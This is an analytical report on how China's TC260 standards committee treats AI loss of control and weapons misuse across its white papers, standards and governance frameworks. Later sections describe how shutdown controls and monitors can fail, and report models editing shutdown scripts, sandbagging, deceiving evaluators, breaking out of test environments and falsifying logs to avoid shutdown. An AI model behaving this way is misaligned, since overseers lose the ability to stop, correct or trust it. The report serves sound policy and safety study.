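# Loss of control and frontier AI risks in the documents of TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee

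## TC260 and its first AI documents, 2019 to early 2024

TC260, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, drafts China's national standards for cybersecurity, data protection and, increasingly, artificial intelligence (AI). It formally belongs to the Standardization Administration of China but works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. Since 2019 TC260 has published documents on the dangers of AI, from a white paper on standardization to successive editions of an AI Safety Governance Framework. Much of the material covers familiar problems such as illegal content, leaked personal data, biased decisions and hacked systems. A smaller part covers the main frontier AI risks, meaning risks of very large harm from the most capable general-purpose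 AI. These are loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, and the misuse of AI for weapons or cyberattacks.

TC260 cannot make law, but its documents matter because Chinese regulators write AI rules in general terms and rely on the committee for the details. In July 2023 the CAC and six other bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, a regulation that calls for a security assessment in Article 17. TC260 then supplied the criteria for that assessment, as SESEC, the office of Europe's seconded standardization expert in China, has explained. The Carnegie Endowment treats even the nonbinding governance framework as a possible preview of technical standards and perhaps of regulation, and expects it to have effects abroad because so much AI development happens in China.

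### Kinds of document and their force

The committee's output ranges from discussion papers to national standards. In rising order of formal force:

| Kind of document | Formal force | Example among the early AI texts |
|---|---|---|
| White paper | None; analysis and proposals for future standards | White papers of 2019 and 2023 |
| Practice guide | None; advice from the committee's secretariat | Ethics guideline of January 2021 |
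| Technical document | Voluntary on its face, though regulators can use it as a yardstick | TC260-003 of February 2024 |
| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | Voluntary, unless a law or an official procedure relies on it | GB/T 45654-2025 |
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | Binding | None |

The secretariat issues practice guides to publicize cybersecurity standards and offer practical direction, according to the foreword of TC260's *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a draft guide to the safe use of AI. National standards rank higher because the state's standards authorities issue them, even when TC260 has drafted them. The "T" in "GB/T" marks a standard as recommended.

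A document's formal rank is an imperfect guide to what a company has to do. TC260-003 is only a technical document, but a company that wants to file a generative AI service with the authorities must assess the service against it and submit the assessment report. A recommended standard that is not tied to such a procedure may have less effect in practice.

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety", the prevention of accidents, and "security", protection against deliberate attack. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which has translated most of these texts, used "security" for the 2019 white paper and "safety" for the 2024 generative AI requirements, although TC260's own English title for the requirements uses "security". The different English words are therefore not evidence that the committee's focus shifted from deliberate attacks to loss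 of control.

### Malfunction and escape

"Loss of control" has become a common term in AI policy, but its meaning is not fully settled. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) traces its use in California's Senate Bill 53, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the safety policies of some frontier AI companies. *Reframing AI loss of control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) examines what control of an AI is and how people could lose it. The Chinese word is *shikong* (失控). A glossary from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, quotes the second edition of the governance framework on the need to prevent "incidents where AI loses control". The term can mean either that a system no longer runs as intended or that people lose control over it.

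A self-driving car that mistakes a doctored stop sign for a speed limit sign and drives on has malfunctioned, but its owner can still switch it off, the manufacturer can recall it, and a better vision system would fix the fault. A model that copies itself to other servers so that nobody can delete it has escaped human control, even if every component is working perfectly. Malfunction and escape can overlap, as when a fault disables the off switch, but they call for different remedies. Testing and redundancy help against malfunction, while guarding against escape also requires assessing what the system can do when people try to restrain it.

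### The white papers of 2019 and 2023

The first document in the series is TC260's *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* (2019). The committee's working group on big data security wrote it with universities and companies, including Baidu, Huawei, Alibaba and IBM's Chinese arm. At that time TC260 had no official security standard for AI itself. Its work in the area dealt with iris scanners, fingerprint readers, smart door locks and car electronics.

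The white paper is fairly concrete about misuse. TC260 warns that AI is automating cyberattacks that used to take a lot of skilled labour, including advanced persistent threats, the long and covert intrusions usually associated with states. It cites a university team that in 2018 tuned an AI program on only 500 login verification codes and could then crack a code within 0.05 seconds. It also describes weapons that find and strike their targets automatically, and says that letting such weapons choose whom to kill would gravely threaten personal safety. In all the military examples, AI steers, aids or disguises a weapon. The chapter on risks does not mention AI helping someone make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon.

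The white paper discusses control mostly in terms of malfunction. TC260 notes that designers cannot test every state of a complex system, and that a system that keeps learning after release may behave in ways that are hard to predict. Both points appear under the heading of infrastructure, alongside software vulnerabilities. The white paper also lists "controllability" as a security attribute, but defines it as the ability to control AI assets so that people do not abuse AI, on purpose or by accident. The risk chapter does not mention AI that deceives its operators, copies itself or resists correction.

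The committee's definition of AI security has the same limit. It covers measures against attack, interference, illegal use and accidents that keep an AI system running stably and reliably. It then lists seven properties those measures should guarantee, including integrity, robustness and fairness. Controllability is not among them, although the list of attributes shortly before includes it. A system that ran stably while evading its operators would violate the general principle that AI should be people-centred, but the definition appears to contain nothing more specific that would rule it out.

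TC260's white paper includes a survey of foreign ethics principles, which lists "human control" among the Asilomar principles, drawn up by a conference of AI researchers in 2017. It also cites a British parliamentary committee's view that nobody should ever give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings. But the working group left these principles out of its own account of risk. It proposed new standards for products already on the market, and suggested smart door locks, smart speakers and automated customer service as early candidates. Starting with existing products was reasonable in 2019, when most Chinese AI companies sold computer vision or speech recognition. A second edition of the white paper followed in 2023.

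### The ethics guideline of January 2021

On 5 January 2021 TC260 issued a practice guide on preventing the ethical *anquan* risks of AI (人工智能伦理安全风险防范指引). According to SESEC, the guide is for organizations and individuals who research, design, manufacture or deploy AI. It sets basic requirements for everyone, then separate preventive measures for research and development, design and manufacture, deployment, and use. *Artificial intelligence developers, suppliers in China receive guidelines on ethical risks* (Xu, 2021) traces the guide to a 2019 document on fairness, security and privacy. That document is probably the set of governance principles that an expert committee under the science ministry published in June 2019. One of the principles was that AI should be "secure and controllable".

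The guide includes loss-of-control risk, *shikongxing fengxian* (失控性风险), as one of its classes of ethical risk. SESEC's English summary mentions harm to social values, individual rights and fairness, as well as blurred responsibility. It doesn't include TC260's definition of the loss-of-control class or the wording of the developers' duties, so the scope of the class is unclear from the summary alone.

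*Shikong* is a broad term. In ordinary Chinese it describes a vehicle that no longer responds to its driver, so it easily fits a self-driving car that malfunctions. It also fits a self-replicating model, since each new copy makes the system harder to shut down. Under the word's ordinary meaning, the class therefore includes both malfunction and escape, without distinguishing between them.

CCID's *人工智能伦理风险与治理研究* (2025), a study by a government-linked research institute, still lists loss of control (*shikongxing fengxian*) as one of five types of ethical risk from AI, alongside infringement of rights, discrimination, harm to society and unclear responsibility. This classification has a practical consequence in China's system. In 2021 it meant that loss of control was covered in a practice guide, which gave advice but carried no penalties, and companies did not have to show that they had followed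 it.

### TC260-003 and its successor

The arrival of public chatbots changed the committee's task. In February 2024 it released technical document TC260-003, titled *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) in CSET's translation. The drafting organizations included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud, Zhipu AI and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The document supports the 2023 Interim Measures and applies to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China.

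The fourth chapter, on general provisions, contains a single sentence on frontier risks. Under it, providers "shall" pay close attention to the long-term risks of generative AI. TC260 asks them to be cautious about AI that might be able to deceive people, copy itself or alter itself, and to watch for the use of generative AI in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. The draft TC260 circulated in October 2023 already mentioned deception and biological weapons.

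The sentence lists deception, self-replication and self-modification, which are capabilities of the AI itself. Each would make it harder for people to notice a problem or correct it. With these, TC260 has moved well beyond the malfunctions of 2019 towards escape from human control. The sentence also lists malware and two kinds of weapon, which are misuse risks. It does not mention nuclear or radiological weapons, or an AI that resists being switched off.

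The obligation is weak, however. TC260 words it as a duty ("shall") but sets no measure of compliance. Other requirements in the document are exact. For example, a provider may not train on a data source if more than 5 per cent of the material in it is illegal or "unhealthy". The safety assessment that a provider submits when filing covers the training data, the content the model generates and the questions it refuses to answer. It does not require the provider to find out whether its model can deceive a tester or copy itself. The document also covers only services to the public, so it does not apply to a developer's unreleased models, where a new capability of this kind would presumably appear first.

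The national standard GB/T 45654-2025 grew out of TC260-003. CSET translates its title as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and the Standardization Administration issued it jointly on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. TC260 proposed the standard and administers it, and the AI company DeepSeek joined the drafters.

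The sentence on long-term risks is gone, and nothing replaces it. The new text is otherwise far more detailed than the old one. Its reference methods for assessment call for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be free of 31 listed risks. The model should refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it ought to answer. The 31 risks fall into five groups:

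- violations of "socialist core values", such as incitement to subvert state power or the promotion of terrorism
- discrimination
- commercial violations
- violations of other people's rights
- inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medicine and finance

A model that assists with some kinds of misuse could still fail this test. An assessor might count instructions for a chemical weapon as a danger to national security, or under the catch-all item for other content prohibited by law. But the SAMR standard does not require any test questions about weapons or malware. Its technical security clauses, on hidden backdoors and malicious inputs, protect the model from attackers and do not cover harm the model might do to others. The assessment does even less to detect self-replication and deception, because it checks only a sample of individual answers for forbidden content.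 A model could pass every question and still be able to copy itself to another server.

TC260 dropped the sentence from the first draft of the national standard in May 2024, less than three months after publishing it in TC260-003. The finished standard gives no reason for the removal. One plausible explanation is that the sentence did not fit the assessment appendix, which pairs requirements with a method of checking, an expected result and a rule for judging compliance. An instruction to "pay close attention" to something gives an assessor nothing to check. The committee may also have wanted to handle such risks elsewhere, since it published the first AI Safety Governance Framework that September. Providers preparing a filing under the standard now have a longer list of tests to pass, none of which concerns an AI that escapes human control.

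## The first two AI Safety Governance Frameworks, 2024 and 2025

On 9 September 2024, TC260 addressed long-term risks again in its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). The framework lists the risks the committee sees in AI, from biased training data to machines that seize power, and gives a response to each. TC260 wrote it to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, the Chinese government's 2023 proposal for international cooperation on AI. The framework is not binding, and nothing in its text ties it to a filing procedure like the one that gave TC260-003 its force.

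### The method of Framework 1.0

The framework covers 26 risks in two classes. Thirteen are inherent risks, which come from the models, the data or the systems that run them. Examples are outputs nobody can explain, poisoned training data and hidden backdoors. The other thirteen are application risks, which TC260 divides into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks. The framework then lists 21 technical countermeasures and ten "comprehensive governance measures", such as registration, labelling and international cooperation. It also gives guidelines for developers, service providers, users in key sectors and the general public. A closing table pairs each risk, by number, with one or more of the technical countermeasures.

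The table lets a reader look up what TC260 proposes against any given risk. Its governance column is much coarser. All thirteen application risks share the same five governance measures, so AI that seizes control gets the same treatment there as the "information cocoons" that personalized news feeds create. The technical column is more specific:

| Risk in Framework 1.0 | Technical countermeasure in the closing table |
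|---|---|
| AI becoming uncontrollable in the future, 3.2.4(c) | Emergency controls for AI in key sectors, 4.2.4(b) |
| Misuse of dual-use items and technologies, 3.2.2(c) | Limits on services, 4.2.2(a); tracing of end use, 4.2.2(b) |
| Abuse for cyberattacks, 3.2.1(d) | Protection of the model against interference and tampering, 4.2.1(a) |
| Failures of AI in transport, energy, medicine and similar fields, 3.2.2(a) | Tracing of end use, 4.2.2(b) |
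| Improper content and poisoning in training data, 3.1.2(b) | Five data measures, including the exclusion of weapons data, 4.1.2(c) |

Some of these pairings are odd. End-use tracing, for example, is meant to catch people who build weapons of mass destruction, and it is hard to see how it would help with a malfunctioning self-driving car. The drafters may not have worked through the table row by row, so a poor match in one row is weak evidence of what the committee thinks about that risk.

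### The loss-of-control item

Item 3.2.4(c), the last of the 26 risks, is a single sentence listing five things AI might do: acquire external resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek external power, and try to seize control from humans. All five concern escape from human control. Item 3.2.2(a) covers malfunction separately, listing "loss of control" alongside interruptions and declining performance as results of improper use or outside attack. The 2021 ethics guideline had a single class whose name could cover both kinds of risk.

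The list in 3.2.4(c) only partly matches the one in TC260-003 from seven months earlier. Both include self-replication, but 3.2.4(c) omits deception and self-modification. Deception is probably the more serious omission, because a system that started copying itself or gathering resources would have to hide this from its operators to get very far.

TC260 classifies the item under ethical risks, together with discrimination and changing attitudes to work, fertility and education. This seems an odd place for an attempt to seize control from humanity, and it narrows the response because the framework has only two technical measures against ethical risks. One is to filter training data and check outputs for discrimination. The other, 4.2.4(b), is the only measure the table assigns to loss of control. Under it, AI in government departments, critical information infrastructure, and areas that directly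 affect public safety or health should have efficient emergency management and control measures. The table also assigns this measure to the disruption of the "traditional social order".

Suppose a company has just trained a new model, and during internal tests the model copies itself to a rented server. Measure 4.2.4(b) would not apply, because nobody has deployed the model in a key sector yet. If a power company were already using it, emergency controls might stop the copy in the control room, but the one on the rented server would keep running. The measure also takes effect only after something has gone wrong, and nothing in the pairing would help the company find out beforehand that its model could copy itself.

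Other parts of the framework are more useful here. The guidelines advise developers to run regular safety tests, to use sandboxes (closed environments where a program can't harm anything outside), and to make sure commercial versions can be rolled back to earlier ones. They advise users in key sectors to keep AI under human authorization and to be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident. Measure 5.7 calls for emergency plans and drills, but the table links it only to flaws in AI systems, such as backdoors and supply chain problems. The testing guidelines mention neither self-replication nor power-seeking, so a developer could follow all of them without testing for the behaviour in 3.2.4(c).

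### Weapons, cyberattacks and registration

The misuse item, 3.2.2(c), is more concrete. TC260 warns that AI could greatly reduce the skill that non-experts need to design, synthesize, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. It also warns of cyber weapons that automatically find and exploit vulnerabilities across a wide range of targets. TC260-003 did not mention nuclear weapons or missiles, or explain that AI makes the danger worse by reducing the skill required.

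Both paired countermeasures apply to the provider's service. Under 4.2.2(a), providers should set limits that fit the user's actual situation, remove features that people might abuse, and offer nothing beyond the preset scope. Under 4.2.2(b), they should get better at tracing what people end up using an AI system for, to prevent uses such as making weapons of mass destruction. These measures are sensible for a chatbot that runs on the provider's own servers, where the provider can refuse a request and see who made it, but they do little once a user has downloaded the model and runs it on a private machine.

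Excluding weapons data would still have some effect in that case, because it shapes what the model learned in training. Measure 4.1.2(c) calls for strict selection of training data to keep out sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. In the table, however, TC260 pairs the measure with improper training content and data leaks, not with the misuse of dual-use technology. The measure also offers less protection than it seems to, because much of what a weapon-maker needs is ordinary chemistry or microbiology, and removing all of it would make the model much less useful.

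The table offers even less against cyberattacks. The only technical countermeasure it lists for them, 4.2.1(a), protects the model from tampering so that its outputs remain reliable, but a model that has not been tampered with may still write effective malware for a criminal.

The framework's most ambitious proposal for advanced AI, among the governance measures in section 5.1, is registration for AI systems "whose computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold", as well as for systems in specific industries. These systems should have safety protections throughout their life cycle, beginning with design. A capability threshold could in principle cover a powerful model that its developer has never offered to the public, whereas TC260-003 could not cover such a model. But TC260 sets no figure for the threshold, does not name the authority that would keep the register, and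 specifies no consequence for failing to register.

### What Framework 2.0 changed

The second edition appeared on 15 September 2025. The CAC announced it as a TC260 technical document, according to the English version of the announcement in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. China's national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT, organized the drafting under the CAC's guidance. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), a report in the state-run China Daily, says the preface attributes the revision to AI progress "beyond expectation". Reasoning models had become much more capable, and small but effective open models had made AI far easier to deploy.

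SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes three large changes. TC260 added a third class of risk, derivative risks, for the wider effects of AI on society and the environment. It introduced a system for grading risks. It also rearranged the safety guidelines by stage of an AI system's life instead of by type of reader. Framework 1.0 has only the inherent and application classes, although Geopolitechs describes derivative risks as part of that edition too. Escape from human control now belongs to the derivative class, alongside job losses and the consumption of electricity, land and water.

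Framework 1.0 had four numbered principles, on prudence, agile governance, coordination and international openness, and none of them dealt with human control of AI. Framework 2.0 added one on trustworthy application and preventing loss of control, which TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) retains. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) quotes the new principle in both languages. The Chinese version calls for strictly preventing *shikong* (loss-of-control) risks that threaten human survival and development. The English is less clear because it uses the phrase "uncontrolled risks", which could mean almost any danger that nobody has dealt with. Both versions end with the aim of keeping AI always under human control.

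The risk item itself has changed less. The 2025 text still lists AI acquiring external resources, replicating itself, becoming self-aware, seeking external power and competing with humans for control, but it now begins with the possibility of a sudden, unexpected "leap" in intelligence. Tests at fixed intervals could miss a leap that happens between them, and emergency controls would have to be in place before anyone knew they were needed.

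The translations also differ in how firmly they state the danger. In the official English of Framework 1.0, "there is a risk" of AI doing these things. The Chinese of Framework 2.0 uses *bu paichu* (不排除), "cannot be ruled out", and the English that Tsinghua CISS quotes uses "may". "Cannot be ruled out" is a weaker claim than "there is a risk", and it is easier for a large group of drafters to agree on, including those who find the idea far-fetched. Someone who reads only the English of 1.0 could therefore overestimate how convinced the committee was.

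The English version of 2.0 also adds some causal links. In it, the leap *enables* AI to acquire resources, copy itself and develop self-awareness, which could *drive* it to seek power. The Chinese lists these developments one after another. The difference is important because loss of control does not require self-awareness, and an official who waited for signs of self-awareness could miss a system that was already evading its operators. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, from the American research organization RAND, reports that researchers have already found warning signs in advanced models, including deception.

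Chinese commentators drew attention to the new emphasis. Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote an explainer of the second edition that counts the treatment of extreme risks among the most important updates, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). He credits the framework with bringing "existential risks" into policy considerations, and his examples are the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and AI that evolves uncontrollable behaviour. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory goes further in a commentary on the CAC's website, which Jiang summarizes. He describes a "major leap" in governance logic, from preventing risks to ensuring that technology remains under human control.

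Hong is right about the emphasis, but less so if he means that the subject was new, because both of his examples were already in Framework 1.0. The change in 2025 was that TC260 made preventing loss of control a principle for the whole document and tied it to human survival. Wang's claim is harder to accept, because most of the framework still deals with ordinary risks and a commentary on the regulator's own website is not an independent assessment.

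### Weapons knowledge and open models

Framework 2.0 uses *shikong* in one more sense. Its item on weapons concerns "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Here people lose control of knowledge that existing safeguards against the spread of weapons are supposed to contain, though the AI may be working as its owner intends. Counting mentions of "loss of control" in the document would therefore overstate its concern about rogue AI.

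TC260 says that developers train models on huge and varied collections of text, which include the basic theory behind such weapons. Many systems also use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model searches a database or the web and uses what it finds in its answer. TC260 warns that without effective management, extremists and terrorists could use this combination to acquire the relevant knowledge and then design, make and use the weapons.

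Sheehan and Singer quote the second edition as again proposing to exclude sensitive weapons data from training. This older countermeasure does not cover retrieval, because a model that was not trained on a paper about nerve agents can still find one in a search, summarize it and answer questions about it. The "safety guardrails" in Framework 2.0 address this risk better. According to Tsinghua CISS, these are filters that use lists of rules and separate classifier models to detect and block dangerous inputs and outputs. An output filter checks the finished answer, so it can catch weapons instructions whether the model learned them in training or retrieved them in a search.

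Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download the model, remove its filters and train it further. TC260 acknowledges part of this problem in the second edition, where it warns that open-source foundation models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". The countermeasure Sheehan and Singer quote is a stronger assessment of how security flaws spread from foundation models and open-source models.

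This would help a hospital that builds an application on an open model and doesn't want to inherit its defects, a problem Framework 1.0 already covered in item 3.2.1(e), but it would do nothing about a criminal who deliberately changes the model. To address that risk, a developer would have to test before release what the model can do after someone retrains it for harmful purposes, and withhold the weights if the results are dangerous enough.

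### Risk grading

Framework 1.0 had already proposed classifying and grading AI systems by their features, functions and application scenarios. The second edition grades the risks by level of intelligence, application scenario and scale of use. SESEC lists the five resulting levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. TC260 leaves sector regulators to adapt the scheme. Work on a formal standard for it began within days.

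The level of intelligence is the most promising of the three factors for frontier risks, because it lets a regulator treat a model as dangerous because of what it can do. The other two factors could lower the grade of a new model in a laboratory, which has no application scenario and almost no users. If graders average the three factors, they may rate the model as low risk when its developers know least about it. The scheme could catch such a model before release if a high level of intelligence is enough on its own to put a system in the top grades. Relying on sector regulators is also a difficulty. A banking regulator can grade a system that approves loans, but a general-purpose model still in training does not belong to any sector.

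### Stopping a system that resists

Framework 2.0 also adds measures for when humans start to lose control of an AI system. For "extreme situations", TC260 suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control". A new appendix on trustworthy AI begins by calling for a control system that ensures "humans retain the final decision-making authority" at critical stages. Tsinghua CISS adds monitoring, emergency response and regular tests by developers of whether a model might pose a loss-of-control risk. In the English version, developers "will be required" to run these tests, but the corresponding Chinese has no word for a requirement, and a voluntary document could not impose one.

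How well these measures would work against a system that resists shutdown depends on engineering details that the brief wording leaves out. Suppose an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with tools, runs a hospital's computer network, and the staff decide to switch it off. If the one-click control sends the agent an instruction to stop, it works only if the agent obeys. If the control cuts the power, or cancels the agent's passwords and network access from a separate machine that the agent can't reach, it works even if the agent doesn't obey. A circuit breaker also needs a trigger that the agent can't manipulate. One that relied on the agent's own activity reports would work only if the agent reported honestly.

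Final human authority is weaker when it depends on the agent's cooperation, as with a rule that the agent must ask before it deletes patient records. Requiring a doctor's key for any deletion in the database removes that dependence, although the doctor may still approve the wrong deletion if the agent describes it misleadingly.

Two measures in Framework 1.0 would work fairly well against loss of control, although the table links neither to that risk. The ability to return quickly to human or traditional methods does not depend on the AI's cooperation. It also makes the decision to shut the system down much easier, since a hospital that cannot work without its agent will hesitate. Limits on service, which TC260 intended to address misuse, can also restrict what a system that resists control can do, provided that they remove its access to tools and networks rather than just instruct it not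 to use them.

Both editions also include alignment, the attempt to give AI systems values compatible with human ones. A successfully aligned system would not resist human control in the first place, but alignment offers no backup if it fails. Tests for loss of control are better timed because they take place before release, while people can still keep the model contained. Even these tests assume some cooperation, because a model that recognizes a test may behave well until it is over. Testers can reduce this problem by giving the model every incentive to show what it can do and by examining its internal workings as well as its answers.

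None of the shutdown controls can stop a copy of a model running on someone else's server. Because TC260 lists self-replication among the risks, the developer has to test in a sandbox whether a model can copy itself, and keep it off outside networks until the result is known.

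## New standards and Framework 3.0, 2025 and 2026

The 2024 and 2025 frameworks were advisory, but TC260 can give its advice more effect by writing standards that companies can check themselves against. In January 2025 the committee circulated a draft AI Safety Standards System. At about the same time, Ding Xuexiang, the party leader in charge of science and technology, argued in Davos that safety and development do not conflict. He compared AI to driving on a highway, where drivers can't accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. AI Safety in China, the newsletter of the Beijing organization Concordia AI, reported the speech.

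On 22 September 2025, a week after Framework 2.0, TC260 released a practice guide to help organizations classify, grade and respond to AI security incidents. According to AI Safety in China, the guide does not explicitly address frontier risks. This is surprising because Framework 2.0 had just recommended circuit breakers for AI in extreme situations. A company could still apply the general procedure to a model that had copied itself to an outside server, but it would probably have to judge the severity itself. On 25 September, the committee called for work on a standard for the risk grading in Framework 2.0.

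### Standards for agents

In 2026 TC260 set up an AI Safety Working Group, known as WG9, and its work plan for the year made agent safety one of six priorities for AI safety standards. This focus on agents was partly a response to OpenClaw, an autonomous agent that attracted a surge of attention early in the year and prompted several warnings from Chinese cybersecurity authorities.

That spring the committee published a 90-page report on agents, summarized in AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. TC260 divides an agent's abilities into perception, planning, memory and action, and identifies 11 threats with measures against each. Most of the threats are everyday operational problems, such as leaked data, unauthorized use of tools and failures that spread between systems. Two of the measures go beyond such problems: limits on an agent's scope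 and autonomy, and mechanisms that let people intervene.

Concordia AI sees these measures as a sign of "some concern" about loss of human control. It is a member of WG9, so it knows the committee well but isn't independent of it. Its cautious reading is plausible, but a company needs a way to intervene whether an agent misunderstands an order or resists one, so the measures alone don't show which case the drafters had in mind.

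TC260 also proposes eight new standards in the report and wants six of them within one or two years. The first is a basic security framework for agents, and others cover testing, connections between agents, collaboration among agents, and the classification of applications. The testing standard is the most promising for addressing loss of control, because it could require developers to check whether an agent evades a shutdown command. GB/T 45654-2025, the standard for public chatbots, contains no such test.

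In May the CAC and other departments issued joint guidelines on agents. By September, frontier risks were on the regulator's own agenda. AI Safety in China headlined its 10 September brief "China's AI regulator flags loss-of-control and AIxBio risks". "AIxBio" means the risks of combining AI with biology, such as AI helping someone make a dangerous pathogen.

### The preface and principles of Framework 3.0

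TC260 released the third framework four days later, on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's Cybersecurity Week. According to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the announcement on the Xinhua news agency's website, TC260 drafted the text under the CAC's guidance with the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, the CAC's data and technology centre, and other institutes and companies. Warnings from researchers at the American developer Anthropic that AI could escape human control had already drawn attention in China, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that day.

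In the preface, TC260 describes AI as moving from "answering questions" to "performing tasks", thanks to better planning, memory and reasoning. It warns that AI is making cyberattacks more automated and that dangers in cyberspace are spreading into the physical world. It also says AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each round of progress speeds up the next. TC260 calls for attention and vigilance over whether the technology will advance beyond people's ability to foresee and control it.

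This is a firmer position than in Framework 2.0, which only left open the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. TC260 now presents the acceleration as visible, though the preface gives no figures for it. If TC260 is right, its yearly revisions could soon lag behind the technology.

TC260 begins the principles by calling innovation the first priority. In the same passage, it asks for active research into consensus norms on catastrophic AI risks. This request does not limit what developers may do now. TC260 does not define "catastrophic" there or say who would have to agree on the norms, though in the principle on international cooperation it names the World AI Cooperation Organization as a platform for building a global governance framework.

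Principle 1.1 recommends regulatory sandboxes, where companies test new technology under supervision and have room to make mistakes. TC260 adds that the risks must be controllable. This condition is important for frontier AI because a company may not be able to undo a failed trial.

Principle 1.5 keeps its 2025 heading, on trustworthy application and preventing loss of control, but its text has changed. The earlier version covered loss-of-control risks that threaten human survival and development. In the new version, TC260 gives loss of control over agents' behaviour as its example of a prominent risk. Human survival now appears in principle 1.1, in a list of things to protect that also includes national security and the public interest.

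Much of the new wording closely follows a speech by President Xi Jinping. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi called for "laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems". Principle 1.5 lists the same four elements in the same order, followed, as in the speech, by the prevention of abuse and malicious use. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the American research institute MIRI, quotes the speech in a collection of statements that suggest China is willing to cooperate on AI.

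The match with the president's formula gives the principle political weight that a technical committee could not give it alone. It also makes the wording weak evidence of what the committee's own experts believe, since a body under the CAC would be unlikely to leave the formula out. However, the formula may also draw on TC260's wording, because TC260 was already using "preventing loss of control" as a heading in 2025.

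### Loss of control as a present fault

The most important change in Framework 3.0 is in the list of risks. Escape from human control is still a derivative risk, alongside AI's effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics. But TC260 now also treats loss of control as a fault of present-day models and agents, and it lists examples in both of the other classes:

| Place in Framework 3.0 | What goes wrong | Class |
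|---|---|---|
| 2.1.1(d) | A model takes permissions without authorization, deceives evaluators, hides its abilities or refuses instructions | Inherent |
| 2.2.1(b) | An agent misunderstands its task or strays from it, or an attacker hijacks its goal | Application |
| 2.2.2(d) | One robot goes out of control and the failure spreads through a group | Application |
| 2.2.3(c) | An agent with a legitimate task attacks a computer system on its own | Application |
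| Introduction to chapter 2 | AI escapes human control | Derivative |

Item 2.1.1(d) is the clearest case. It is listed alongside "hallucination", the tendency of models to make things up, as another way a model can be unsafe. It brings back deception, which was absent from the loss-of-control item in Framework 1.0, and adds refusing instructions, which even TC260-003 had left out.

TC260 also attributes this behaviour to the model trying to complete a task or reach a goal. A model with an ordinary assignment may take extra permissions because they help it finish, or ignore a shutdown command because stopping would leave the work undone. This explanation is more useful to developers than the earlier frameworks' references to self-awareness, because developers can test what a model does when following a rule would keep it from reaching its goal.

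In a box below the item, TC260 cites industry reports of three kinds of incident. Some models kept working after a user told them to shut down, and changed or disabled the shutdown script. Others recognized they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done to get a more favourable result. A third group exploited weaknesses in a test environment to raise their scores, broke out of it and intruded into real systems. TC260 does not name the models or their developers.

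Each kind of incident undermines a different safeguard. A shutdown script cannot reliably stop a model that can edit it. A model that hides its abilities may receive too low a risk grade, since the grade depends partly on its level of intelligence. The break-outs are the most worrying because they mean that a safety test can itself cause harm if the test environment is not secure. TC260 similarly says that such behaviour challenges both people's ability to operate and interrupt AI and the validity of safety evaluations.

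Chinese researchers have found similar behaviour in experiments, some of which AI Safety in China describes. A team from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile tested ten leading models in situations where they could complete a task only by doing something malicious. Eight of the ten misbehaved in more than 65 per cent of cases. When agents perceived a risk of shutdown, they falsified logs and hid errors to keep running. The researchers designed the situations to force a choice between the task and the rules, so the percentages do not show how often models misbehave in ordinary use.

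The evidence is less clear on whether more capable models are harder to catch misbehaving. In the same study, better reasoning shifted misbehaviour from deception towards open rule-breaking without reducing it. The models justified the rule-breaking to themselves. By contrast, Yang Min's team at Fudan University found that weaker agents did harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised their actions as legitimate. If the Fudan result holds more widely, passing safety tests will be weaker evidence of safety as models improve. AI Safety in China reports that Concordia AI's monitoring for the first quarter of 2026 found safeguards against misuse improving while safety against loss of control stagnated.

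Calling loss of control a present fault gives developers a reason to look for it now, but it may also lead them to treat each case as an isolated bug. Taking permissions, gathering outside resources and deceiving evaluators are also steps a model would need to escape human control permanently. A developer who finds a model doing one of these things should therefore fix the fault and also ask how far the model could have gone.

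This connection isn't easy to see in the framework because TC260 groups its technical countermeasures by class of risk. The countermeasures for derivative risks take up about one page of the Chinese text, and those for application risks take up about three. An appendix on managing the risks of agents takes up about nine. Length is only a rough guide to importance, but it suggests that the drafters put more work into agents already in use than into AI that might permanently escape control.

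### Agents, robots and cyberattacks

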